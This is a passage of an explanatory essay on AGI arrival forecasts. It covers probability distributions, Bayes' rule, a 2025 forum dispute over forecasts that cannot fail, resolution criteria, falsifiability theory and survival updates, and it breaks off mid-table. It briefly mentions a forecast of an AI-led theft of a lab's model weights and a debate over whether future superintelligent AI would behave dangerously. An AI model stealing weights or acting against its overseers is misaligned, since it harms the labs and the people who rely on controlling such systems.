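# AI arrival forecasts and dated prophecies: what a missed prediction shows

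## Dated prophecies, forecast distributions and the dispute between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Researchers and entrepreneurs have predicted its arrival since the 1960s, at first mostly by naming a year or a number of years within which it would arrive. Forecasters now more often publish probabilities spread over decades and revise them over time. Critics object that nobody can refute such a forecast, and they compare the forecasters to religious groups that set a date for the end of the world and later explain why it didn't happen. Defenders answer that a sensible person changes an estimate in response to new evidence.

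The singularity, a larger event than AGI, is a predicted point at which machine intelligence outgrows human intelligence and transforms the world. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects it in 2045. AGI could arrive without a singularity if machines reached the human level and then improved only slowly, so a date for one is not necessarily a date for the other.

People also disagree about what AGI means. *Define AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work*, a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the definition in its title and gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027. The same forecaster would presumably give a lower probability for that year if the definition also included jobs like plumbing.

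### From a year to a set of probabilities

Someone who says "AGI will arrive in 2030" has picked one year. Provided that everyone agrees on what counts as arrival, anybody can check the claim on 1 January 2031. A forecast distribution is a set of probabilities giving how likely the event is to happen by each future date. Suppose that a forecaster writes down these invented numbers at the end of 2026:

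| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 14% | 22% |
| 2029 | 10% | 32% |
| 2030 | 8% | 40% |
| 2031 | 6% | 46% |
| 2032 | 5% | 51% |
| 2033 | 4% | 55% |
| 2034 to 2040 | 15% (about 2% a year) | 70% |
| After 2040, or never | 30% (thinly spread) | |

The middle column has to add up to 100%, and the last row covers the possibility that AGI comes very late or not at all. The right-hand column is a running total, so its 2030 row gives the probability of AGI by the end of that year, which is 40%. The median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. It falls in 2032, when the running total passes 50%. The modal year is the year with the highest probability, here 2028.

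The modal year comes four years before the median because the probability for each year rises quickly and then falls slowly. Forecasts of a new technology often have this lopsided shape, since its arrival can be delayed indefinitely but can only come so soon.

A journalist who wanted a single year from this forecaster could justify printing either 2028 or 2032. Yet the forecaster gave 2028, the "most likely" year, only a 14% chance. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, a reader who remembers the headline will think the forecast failed, even though the forecaster never gave arrival by then more than a 22% chance. Much of the dispute over missed dates starts from this gap between a single year and a distribution, including some of the dispute over *AI 2027*, a scenario with a year in its title whose authors hold distributions.

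A single probability for one date, such as the 25% by 2027 above, is one cell of the right-hand column. Two people could agree on that cell while one puts the remaining 75% between 2027 and 2032 and the other puts it after 2060.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability that fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. For a hypothesis H and evidence E it reads:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

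For example, a forecaster might start with a 20% chance that AGI is "near", meaning it comes within ten years, and an 80% chance that it is "far", meaning it comes later or never. A company then announces a trial in which an AI agent will attempt a month of an office worker's job without help. The forecaster thinks the agent has an 80% chance of succeeding if AGI is near and a 20% chance if it is far.

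Of 100 hypothetical worlds consistent with what the forecaster knows today, AGI is near in 20, and the agent succeeds in 16 of those. AGI is far in the other 80, and the agent also succeeds in 16 of those. AGI is therefore near in half of the 32 worlds where the agent succeeds, so a success should raise the forecaster's probability that AGI is near from 20% to 50%. A failure leaves 4 worlds where AGI is near and 64 where it is far, so the probability should drop to about 6%.

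The same calculation is quicker in odds. The forecaster starts at 1 to 4 for near against far. Success is four times as probable under near as under far, so the likelihood ratio is four. Multiplying the starting odds by four gives 1 to 1.

The 80% and the 20% are judgments about how likely the event would be under each hypothesis, and the rule does not supply them. Two people who both apply the rule correctly can therefore disagree more after the same event than they did before it. A likelihood ratio of one means that the event is not evidence either way.

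### The forum exchange of December 2025

A small version of the dispute about AGI forecasts took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion board of a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible and focuses heavily on risks from AI. On 5 December, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) argued in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* that AI investment was very probably a bubble. She hoped its collapse would make the movement rethink its belief that AGI is close.

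She feared that nobody would learn anything, and she described two ways this could happen. She associated the first with Kurzweil, who, she said, looks for a reading of events on which his prediction was right or "essentially correct". She took the second from Elon Musk, who had said every year for about seven years that Tesla's cars would drive themselves, or nearly so, in about a year. She thought AGI forecasters were already moving their dates as Musk had. She wrote that the forecast in *AI 2027* had really been 2028 and was now 2029, and that the median on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, had moved from 2030 to 2033 within 2025. In a footnote she calculated that a median slipping three years per year would reach 2057 by 2033, then conceded that anyone who found this extrapolation ridiculous was right.

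Bouchard wrote of postponed forecasts that "there's nothing inherently wrong with kicking the can down the road," and she knew of no easy way to tell a reasonable adjustment from the same mistake repeated. Her examples are all postponements, most of them from a single year. Over a longer period, forecast dates have also moved earlier. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, the landmark forecast of the early 2020s, which centred on the 2050s. By the time of that retrospective, most of the dates under discussion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

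The philosopher Richard Y Chappell replied on 6 December that what matters for decisions is whether AGI soon is likely enough to warrant precautions, and that a stock-market crash would not show that "yes" had been an unreasonable answer. Similarly, he argued, nobody can say that an election forecaster did a bad job just because a candidate given a 40% chance won. If a forecaster's probabilities are good, such candidates will win about four times in ten. Chappell also wanted more public bets between people who disagree about AGI, but he doubted that losing one should prompt deep soul-searching, because disputes about what it is reasonable to believe beforehand are hard to settle.

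Bouchard agreed with Chappell about that last difficulty. Later in the thread, she complained that he had misread her, since she was really criticizing bad intellectual habits, such as refusing to admit that a prediction had failed. She thought it was worth arguing over whether the chance of AGI within a decade was 50% or 0.1%, even if both numbers justified the same precautions. Chappell stood by his comment.

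On 9 December, three days after Chappell's remark, a commenter called David T best summed up the critics' suspicion. David T wrote that 2027 passing without a singularity might be a blow to people who had staked a lot on that year, but that many others "have already given themselves probabilistic getouts". David T did not expect a singularity "in 2027 or ever".

Bouchard took up the phrase, replying that if you give AGI by 2033 any probability between 10% and 90% and it hasn't arrived when 2034 begins, you can still plausibly maintain that your number was right. She allowed that this is easier at 60% than at 90%, and the difference is considerable. Someone who said 10% expected AGI not to arrive by then. Someone who said 60% gave that outcome a 40% chance, the same chance Chappell's winning candidate had. Someone who said 90% gave it only a 10% chance, so their forecast starts to look awkward.

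She then used election forecasting herself, to make the opposite point from Chappell's. A probabilistic answer "makes perfect sense", she wrote, for a site like FiveThirtyEight, which published forecasts of American elections until it closed in 2025. After a vote, its staff could review the model and measure how far the polls had missed the actual margins. They could also publish their code, list the polls they used and invite outsiders to look for errors, and she thought these checks made the site credible. The "model" behind an AGI forecast is usually somebody's intuition, and whether AGI arrives by the stated year is one of the few outside checks on it. She did not call the getout illegitimate in itself, but she complained that it removes that check.

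Chappell also used elections, but he was answering the original post, three days before the getouts came up. His remark is compatible with this argument, since one result does not discredit a 40% forecast and election forecasters earn their reputations over many results. The remaining dispute is whether AGI forecasters have anything that could substitute for a record of many results. In 2024, Ben Landau-Taylor of the research firm Bismarck Analysis thought they did not. In a passage that *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* reproduces, he cited Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock for the view that predictions of AGI's arrival fall far short of the conditions under which pooled forecasts are useful.

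Some of the disagreement in the thread was about likelihoods in Bayes' sense, although nobody put numbers on them. Bouchard found a market collapse hard to reconcile with AGI by 2033, so for her a crash would be strong evidence that AGI is far off. David T called the two questions "somewhat orthogonal" and recalled that the internet kept growing after its own overpromising companies failed. His view implies a likelihood ratio near one, meaning that a crash would barely change the odds. Bouchard told another commenter why she gave booming investment so little weight as evidence that AGI is near. She wrote that a computer's inability to play decent chess is strong evidence against imminent AGI, but that the ability is only weak evidence for it, as the decades since IBM's chess machine Deep Blue have shown. Her reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Competent chess was to be expected whether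 AGI was near or far, so its likelihood ratio is also near one.

Bouchard, the sceptic, also made a forecast. During the exchange she gave AGI "much less than a 0.05% chance" of arriving within a decade, and she has since written "much less than 0.01%" on her forum profile. A commenter who forecasts for the firm Good Judgment asked whether her figure was a subjective guess. "Of course," she replied, adding that such guesses, including her own, have very little meaning or value.

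Her forecast is nonetheless easier to prove wrong than those she was criticising, if AGI does arrive. She gave AGI within the decade less than one chance in 2,000, so she could hardly dismiss its arrival in that time. Ten years without AGI would do much less to set her apart, because a forecaster who says 40% also thinks that outcome more likely than not. She was willing in principle to bet on her forecast, with an end date of 1 January 2036, but worried about whether the bet would be legal and whether she would be paid. In *Invitation for bets* she called such a wager pointless but offered to make one anyway, for small sums to charity.

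### Two questions in one complaint

The word "getout" combines two complaints, one about a kind of forecast and one about the people who make it, and each needs different evidence.

Whether a forecast distribution can fail depends on its probabilities and on how the event is worded. Judging it requires working out which outcome, or run of outcomes, would count against the probabilities, and how heavily. The forecaster's character is irrelevant. Chappell's 40% candidate and the comparison with FiveThirtyEight both concern this kind of failure.

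A dated record of what people said before and after a prediction failed is evidence of whether they learned from the failure. They may have lowered their confidence in the underlying belief, or they may have kept the belief unchanged and moved the date or reinterpreted the prediction. Bouchard makes this kind of charge in her remarks about Kurzweil and Musk, and in her question about how often millennialist views have ever turned out correct.

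Whether a forecast can be proved wrong and whether the forecaster learns from the result are separate questions. Musk's yearly claims about Tesla could be proved wrong and, by Bouchard's account, were about seven times, without Musk learning anything. A careful person might hold a distribution worded so loosely that no event could count against it, and still revise it honestly every time a relevant result came in. Bouchard asked one commenter what evidence would convince them that the movement's focus on near-term AGI had been a mistake, if a crash would not. Writing down an answer beforehand would help with both questions, because it would define failure and let others check later whether the person changed their mind.

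## Wording a forecast so that it can fail

To make an AGI forecast that can be said to have failed, the forecaster has to write down five things in advance: the event, the resolution criterion, the date, the judge and any condition. The resolution criterion is the rule for deciding whether the event has happened, and the judge applies it. A condition limits the forecast to certain circumstances, such as a world without a ban on large AI systems, and the forecaster makes no claim about what happens otherwise.

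"AGI by 2030" specifies only the event. Even the date is ambiguous, because some readers will take it to mean before 2030 begins and others before it ends. In a stricter version, invented here, an AI system on public sale would, by 31 December 2030, complete at least 450 of 500 remote jobs, drawn at random from a freelance marketplace, well enough that the clients pay in full. Three named economists would announce the result by March 2031. The forecast would be void if a law had kept American companies from training larger models for six months or more. Many people would reject this as a definition of AGI, but they could still tell in 2031 whether the forecaster had been right.

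### "AGI 2027"

The investor Nathan Benaich publishes a yearly review of the field that ends with predictions for the next twelve months. When he launched the ninth edition on 8 October, he pointed to the habit of going back to grade them (Benaich, 2026, *The State of AI Report 2026*). The report's published rule is that each prediction should contain "a named event, a threshold, a deadline" (State of AI Report, 2026). Most of the nine in *AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026) come fairly close. One is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of a leading lab's closed system. But the last prediction reads, in full, "AGI 2027."

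In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), Lee (2026) compared the prediction with the forecasts of two other groups and found that only this one lacked a definition. The deadline is unclear too. Benaich's team will assess the nine predictions in the 2027 edition, and if that comes out in October like the last one, nearly three months of 2027 will remain. The team has already graded one prediction early. In 2025 it predicted that opposition to data centres would sway certain American elections in 2026, and it graded that prediction "partial" in October 2026, a month before the vote.

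The people who made the predictions also grade them. They admit this and advise readers to treat partial grades "with appropriate suspicion". In 2018 they predicted that deep learning would continue to dominate discussion without major alternatives appearing, and a year later they awarded a partial with the comment "Yes, but not entirely clear how to evaluate this." They gave another partial, with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time", to a prediction that somebody would investigate a generative AI company over the 2024 American election. The team also states that it never edits the original wording, yet its note on one of the hits says that the 2024 slides had broadened the prediction. By contrast, when they predicted that the chip-equipment maker ASML would reach a market value of $500 billion and its value was about $165 billion, they had to record a miss.

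Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 13 are partials, including five of the ten made in 2025. "AGI 2027" looks likely to be another. If a system in 2027 does most office work impressively but fails at the rest, graders won't be able to tell from the wording whether the prediction was a hit or a miss.

Outsiders can sometimes supply the criterion a forecast lacks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* translates a prediction by the AI company Anthropic into specific abilities. One is automating the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough computing power to take over perhaps a quarter or more of that work in America. According to the article, this makes the prediction clear, provided that Anthropic doesn't dispute the translation. The company would have to accept it before the predicted date, because afterwards it would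 know which reading suited it.

### Definitions that a judge could apply

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey round from April and May 2026 that defined AGI in detail.

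The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts two milestones of its own. The first is the Automated Coder (AC), which exists once the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the group's version of AGI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, gave dates for the AC.

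| Forecast | Criterion | Judge | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, LEAP | Beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | A majority of LEAP's panelists | For the year of arrival: that it comes before 2100 |
| AC, AI Futures Project | The leading AI company would give up its programmers before its coding AI | None named | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
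| TED-AI, AI Futures Project | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | None named | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| "AGI 2027", State of AI Report | None | Benaich's team | None stated |

LEAP's definition is careful in some ways. It compares the AI with professionals as they performed in 2025, so the bar doesn't rise as people get better at their jobs by using AI. The system must also be on sale, which rules out unreleased models. The word "every" makes the test demanding, because an AI that fails in one occupation fails the whole test. But a footnote on the same page describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. A 90th-percentile accountant is much less skilled than the best accountant alive, and a careless judge could apply either standard.

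LEAP asked its panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Such a vote gives a clear result, although the panel could be slow to recognise AGI or too easily impressed. An earlier LEAP question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of several scenarios in 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objected that such an answer isn't a probability. Someone only 51% sure of a scenario might reasonably guess that nearly all the panelists will choose it, because by 2030 they will have seen which one came true. According to an update quoted in *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute then reworded its report to present the figures as predictions of what panelists would say.

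The condition in LEAP's AGI question is easy to overlook. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that majority vote before 2100 and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. A single forecaster with those two numbers gives AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), though a headline would probably say that experts expect AGI by then. The survey also gives a conditional 75% by 2065, which works out at 60%, so the forecaster's unconditional median date falls between those years, probably in the late 2050s.

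AC has a different weakness. No company is likely to have to choose between keeping all its programmers and keeping all its AI, so a judge would have to guess which it would choose, from evidence that is mostly inside the company. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog complained that outsiders can't verify how much AI speeds up work in the labs and that staff surveys probably exaggerate it. The commenter suggested forecasting public statistics instead, such as American unemployment.

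Another reader told the AI Futures Project that its definition of AGI was "useless" until someone specified "virtually", and compared it to predicting when spaceships will go "almost" the speed of light, where each further percentage point is far harder to gain than the last. "Useless" is too strong, because if AI still can't run a small company or write a decent novel in 2040, nobody will say that TED-AI has arrived. But "virtually" will matter in the borderline years, when people will be arguing about the forecast. The group's own wording also varies. Its November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), describes TED-AI in one place as AIs that can automate all white-collar work and in another as AIs better than top experts at virtually all tasks. The second description changes the earlier definition's "at least as good" to "better" and drops the word "cognitive".

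A precise, measurable criterion can fail to capture what the forecaster meant. *AI 2027* predicted how much the public would care about AI, as measured by a particular survey, and this was the scenario's biggest numerical error. Lifland and colleagues wondered in August whether they should have chosen a better measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier even though the survey showed no change. They may be right about the public mood, but they still recorded the error, as a written criterion requires.

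Some of the gap between published AGI dates comes from these definitions. In August the three AI Futures forecasters' median dates for AC ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, at least twenty years before LEAP's 2050, but AC covers only coding. TED-AI is a fairer comparison. In November AI Futures gave it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, while LEAP's figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. LEAP's definition adds requirements about cost and availability, but TED-AI has to match top experts rather than the 90th percentile. The LEAP survey was also half a year older, and the AI Futures figures assume no slowdown. These differences probably explain only a small part of the gap, so the two groups seem to disagree about the world as well as about definitions.

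### Conditions that can excuse a miss

In its August update, the AI Futures Project decided to make every forecast from then on conditional on things "going as fast as is technically feasible." It admitted in an appendix that it had never been very clear whether its forecasts were about what will actually happen or about what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Its supporting documents implied that the forecasters allowed for slowdowns, but some of them had been assuming there would be none.

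After a slowdown, anyone grading one of the group's older forecasts would therefore have to find out what each forecaster had assumed. The new condition fixes that problem, but taken literally it will never hold, because planning disputes, lawsuits, safety tests and nervous lenders all keep companies from going as fast as they technically could.

Daniel Kokotajlo's August forecast gave AC a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030. Suppose a law passed in 2028 delays the largest training runs by six months, and AC still hasn't arrived at the end of 2031. Kokotajlo could say the forecast is void because its condition failed. A critic could reply that a six-month delay doesn't explain an overshoot of more than a year and a half. The forecast's wording can't settle the dispute because it doesn't specify how large a slowdown has to be to void the forecast, or whether a small one only shifts the dates.

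The collapse in AI investment that Bouchard expects would raise the same problem. Companies would cancel data centres, and progress would presumably slow for reasons unrelated to technical limits. Under the August wording, a forecaster could use the crash as an excuse. By November, Lifland and colleagues had changed the phrase to "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is better, because a crash isn't deliberate and the forecast would still apply, but "substantial" still needs to be defined with a number.

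None of this makes conditional forecasts dishonest. The AI Futures Project wants the condition to fail. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response on 1 December to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. Someone who warns that a bridge will collapse unless the city closes it can't be faulted if the city closes it and the bridge stays up, but nobody will have tested the warning.

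A forecaster can reduce the problem by also publishing a probability that the condition will hold. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of a slowdown at 20%, and the chance of AGI by 2035 at 90% without a slowdown and 40% with one. Of 100 hypothetical worlds, 80 would have no slowdown, and AGI would fail to arrive by 2035 in 8 of those. The other 20 would have a slowdown, and AGI would fail to arrive by 2035 in 12 of those. A forecaster who published only the 90% would therefore have an excuse in 12 of the 20 worlds where AGI is late. The same beliefs imply an unconditional forecast of 80%, and publishing that would leave the forecaster without an excuse in any of the 20.

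Other people have tried to fill this gap for the AI Futures dates. *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, a December 2026 post by Oscar, reports that a panel from the forecasting group Swift Centre gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing will delay TED-AI by a year or more. Oscar estimates that including the panel's forecasts makes the AI Futures median date for TED-AI seven to nine months later. The calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether TED-AI is close or far off, which is doubtful, since alarming progress is one of the likelier causes of a slowdown. The panel's question would also be difficult to resolve, because measuring a delay requires knowing when TED-AI would otherwise have arrived.

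### What refutes a probability

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in the 1930s, that scientific statements are those that evidence could contradict. His leading example was "All swans are white", which a single black swan would disprove, though no number of white swans could prove it. "AGI will arrive by the end of 2030" can also be disproved, given a criterion for AGI and a judge to apply it. But neither outcome would contradict "There is a 70% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030", because it allows for both.

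*Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) quotes Popper's admission that probability statements are "in principle impervious to strict falsification", although science depends on them. He called the problem a touchstone for his theory. The usual way around it, which the paper traces to Antoine Augustin Cournot in 1843, is to treat a sufficiently improbable event as impossible. If a theory gives an outcome a tiny probability and the outcome occurs, people reject the theory.

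Applied carelessly, the rule would reject almost any forecast distribution. The invented forecaster in the first section's table gave AGI a 4% chance of arriving in 2033 and about a 2% chance of arriving in each year from 2034 to 2040. With the limit at 5%, arrival in any of those eight years would refute the forecast, even though the forecaster gave them a combined probability of 19%. Every precise outcome is improbable when the forecaster spreads the probability widely enough. The rule makes sense only if people agree beforehand on a group of outcomes that would count as failure and the group's total probability under the forecast is low.

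The outcome "no AGI by the end of 2030" groups together every later arrival date and the possibility that AGI never arrives. If it happens, a forecast that gave AGI a 10% chance by then has hardly missed. A forecast that gave AGI a 97% chance counts as refuted, because it left only 3% for this outcome, which is below the 5% limit.

The limit is arbitrary. A forecaster who said 96% would be judged wrong, but not one who said 94%, although they held nearly the same opinion. And about three in every hundred well-calibrated 97% forecasts will fail. We can avoid setting a limit by comparing forecasters with one another. Suppose a rival had said 50%. The absence of AGI is 1.8 times as probable under the 10% forecast as under the rival's, which slightly favours the 10% forecaster. It is only about one-seventeenth as probable under the 97% forecast as under the rival's, so a reader who had trusted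 the rival and the 97% forecaster equally should now favour the rival by about 17 to 1.

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project saw evidence that AI progress was speeding up sooner than it had forecast. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

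They wrote that the model was wrong, rather than claiming that a 4% chance had simply come up. They went through possible reasons, from badly chosen numbers to faults in the model's structure, but reached no firm conclusion. That seems the right response, because a failed prediction shows that something in the model or its inputs is wrong but doesn't show what. The observation was also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end there would have been much less for the model to explain.

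### An expert who knows nothing

A critic might respond by demanding that forecasters rule something out completely. Olszewski and Sandroni (2011) proved in *Falsifiability* that this demand would not expose an expert who knows nothing.

In their model, a tester, Alice, wants to hire an expert, Bob, but can't tell whether he knows anything. She therefore asks him for a theory that declares at least one outcome impossible. Bob receives a reward for providing one and incurs a penalty if an outcome it rules out occurs. To make things as hard as possible for an ignorant Bob, the model also assumes that he judges every plan by its worst case.

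In the simplest version, Alice will draw one ball from an urn with balls of ten colours. The reward is $120 and the penalty is $1,000. If Bob has looked inside, he names the rarest colour. That colour makes up at most a tenth of the balls, so his expected penalty is at most $100 and he gains at least $20 on average.

An ignorant Bob who picks red could lose $880, because every ball might be red. But he can choose the colour at random, giving each a one-in-ten chance. Whatever the urn contains, he then has a one-in-ten chance of naming the colour Alice draws, so he too comes out $20 ahead on average. Alice can't solve this by raising the penalty, because if it exceeds $1,200, an informed Bob will refuse the job whenever the colours are equally common.

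Olszewski and Sandroni show that Bob may never be caught, even if Alice keeps testing forever and can make the penalty as large as she likes. Suppose that she records whether a share price rises or falls each day. Bob can pick a random sequence of 20 rises and falls and declare that it will not occur over the first 20 days. His chance of being caught is about one in a million. For the next 21 days he rules out a random sequence of 21, then one of 22, and so on. Some sequence could always falsify his theory, but the chance that one ever will is about one in 500,000.

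The equivalent for AGI would be a forecaster who picks one month at random from the next twenty years and declares that AGI can't possibly arrive in it. This forecast passes Popper's strict test, since arrival in that month would contradict it. But there are 240 months, so the forecaster runs at most a 1-in-240 risk of being wrong and tells readers nothing useful. Asking whether a forecast could be proved wrong is therefore too weak a test. It also matters how likely the forecast was to be proved wrong if the forecaster knew nothing. Olszewski and Sandroni find that more elaborate contracts can separate informed experts from uninformed ones, by penalising an expert for some results that count against the expert's theory without contradicting it.

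*Redeeming Falsifiability?* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) defends the simple contract by changing one assumption, so that an informed Bob can pay to learn more. In the paper's example, Bob must say which of two possible outcomes will not happen. The reward is 250 and the penalty is 600. An informed Bob can pay 50 for a signal that is right three times in four.

An ignorant Bob can only guess, so he is wrong half the time. He expects 250 minus 300, a loss of 50, and refuses the contract. An informed Bob who starts out undecided buys the signal and is then wrong only a quarter of the time. He expects 250 minus 150, minus 50 for the signal, a gain of 50. If he is already at least two-thirds sure, he can skip the signal and still expect to gain 50 or more. He accepts in both cases, so the contract separates the informed Bob from the ignorant one. This would not work if Bob were unable to learn,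 because an undecided expert would then do no better than an ignorant Bob.

This assumption fits AI forecasters fairly well. They can test new models, survey programmers and study company accounts, and the good ones do. The payments fit less well, because forecasters receive attention, and sometimes funding, when they publish, and the penalty for being wrong years later is usually small. If the penalty in the example falls from 600 to 400, the coin-tosser expects a gain of 50 and takes the job. Public bets would add a penalty, but the charity wagers that Bouchard offered would deter few people.

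It is even less realistic to assume that an ignorant expert is pessimistic. Someone who knows little about AI but feels 80% sure would expect to gain 130 from the original contract and would accept it. Whitmeyer and Zhang concede that if the tester doesn't know what an uninformed expert believes, no contract can keep out every uninformed expert while attracting all the informed ones. But if informed experts can learn enough, a contract can still keep out uninformed experts for nearly all the beliefs they might hold.

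Two further assumptions matter for AGI. The original Bob can't revise his theory once he has announced it, but AGI forecasters revise theirs several times a year, so a tester has to save each version with its date. Both models also assume that Alice can see which outcome occurred. She couldn't tell whether "AGI 2027" had come true, so Bob would never have to pay. When dozens of commentators each pick a different year, they resemble one Bob choosing at random, and whoever turns out to be right may not have known more than the others, though neither result suggests that real forecasters are bluffing.

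### Theories with no near-term predictions

The most prominent recent charge of unfalsifiability was made against a theory about AI's behaviour, but its logic also applies to arrival dates. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) replies to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about what future superintelligent AIs would do. It was written on behalf of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work. The paper accepts that it would be unreasonable to demand direct evidence from machines that don't exist yet. But it calls a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if the theory makes predictions only about such machines, "with no testable predictions about earlier systems".

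Barnett and colleagues also complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had not foreseen today's language models and had responded to each new finding by saying that their theory was compatible with it all along. The critics left open whether the two had reinterpreted their old claims or the claims had always been vague, but thought that in either case the theory explained the data only afterwards.

Their essay also argues that evidence from current systems points against the theory. This is in tension with the main charge, because if nothing about current AI can test the theory, current AI can't count against it. The most charitable interpretation is that the theory, read naturally, does make predictions about current systems, and that its defenders avoid refutation by reading it differently. That would be an argument about the defenders, and it would need dated quotations to support it.

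Whether evidence can test a theory depends on what rival theories predict. Suppose one person expects AGI in 2040, another expects it never to arrive, and both are equally confident that coding tools will improve steadily until 2030. Steady improvement would then have a likelihood ratio of one, so it would favor neither view. It would be unfair to call only the first view untestable, since the second has passed no more tests.

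"AGI will arrive some day" and "AGI will never arrive" may agree about the next five years, but they differ in how they can be disproved. AGI's arrival would disprove the second, while no finite wait can disprove the first, though a long one can make it less believable. Two forecasts can also seem to agree because one of them is compatible with every outcome. If one forecaster says that coding tools will double in speed by 2028 and another says that they may or may not, a doubling fits both forecasts, but only the first could have been wrong.

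Mechanize's criticism holds if Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no predictions about current systems while rival theories do. It is much weaker if the rival theories make none either. Both sides could find out which is true by writing down, before the next generation of models appears, how probable they think particular results are.

*AI 2027* included predictions that could be checked long before any AGI date passed. Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that they had put a lot of effort into filling the scenario with "concrete, falsifiable predictions". They found that measurable progress in the first year had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. But someone who expects AGI in 2050 might have predicted similar test scores for 2025. The scores support an early date only to the extent that people with later dates thought them unlikely, and few of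 those people had published numbers to compare.

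## Working out what a missed date should do to a forecast

When a date passes without AGI, the forecaster has to take the probability assigned to past dates and spread it across the remaining ones. This correction, called the survival update, requires no new opinion about AI.

Let F(t) be the probability, in the original forecast, that AGI arrives by time t. If t passes without AGI, the fraction 1 − F(t) of the original probability remains. The chance of arrival by a later time s is the part lying between t and s, divided by what remains:

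P(arrival by s, given none by t) = (F(s) − F(t)) ÷ (1 − F(t))

The new median m is the value of s that makes this one half. Rearranging gives:

F(m) = (1 + F(t)) ÷ 2

The invented forecaster in the first section's table gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If it doesn't, F(m) = (1 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.7, so the old 70% point becomes the new median. The same sum for each empty year gives these dates:

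| No AGI by the end of | Old point that becomes the median | Median date | Years still to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 (the original forecast) | 50% | Late 2032 | About 6 |
| 2027 | 54% | Late 2033 | About 6 |
| 2028 | 61% | Late 2036 | About 8 |
| 2029 | 66% | Early 2039 | About 9 |
| 2030 | 70% | End of 2040 | 10 |

Four years without AGI have moved the median eight years later, though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind about anything. The biggest shift comes in 2028, the modal year, when one year without AGI moves the median three years. Bouchard complained of a slide that fast on Metaculus in 2025, but ruling out a year that has passed probably explains little of it. That alone moves a median three years only if the forecast gave the year a lot of probability, and few people can have thought AGI very likely in 2025 itself.

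A real forecast behaves similarly. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning under uncertainty, divides one of Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts for TED-AI by American presidential term. The forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% after that, with a median of 2030. If the current term ends in January 2029 without TED-AI, the new median is the date by which the original forecast gave a 64% chance of arrival (the 28% ruled out plus half of the remaining 72%). The first two terms add up to 63%, so that date falls just after January 2033, and newspapers could report a three-year postponement.

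Forecasters who can see such postponements coming have no reason to make them in advance. The invented forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2030, including an 8% chance of arriving in 2027. If AGI arrives in 2027, the probability of AGI by 2030 rises to 100%, and otherwise it falls to about 35%. Weighted by their chances, these two results average 40%, which is already the forecast. The date will probably slip a little, but there is a small chance that AGI arrives early instead.

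A survival update cannot make a median earlier. Kokotajlo's AC median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), so other evidence must have outweighed the months without an AC.

### Whether the wait should get shorter

As years pass without AGI, the median date has to move later, but the remaining wait may shrink, stay the same or grow. Suppose three forecasters all have a median at the end of 2036, ten years away, and AGI has not arrived by then.

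| What the forecaster believed | Chance in the next year, at the end of 2026 | The same, at the end of 2036 | New median | Years still to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is equally likely at any time up to the end of 2046 and certain by then | 5% | 10% | End of 2041 | 5 |
| The yearly chance is constant and known | 6.7% | 6.7% | End of 2046 | 10 |
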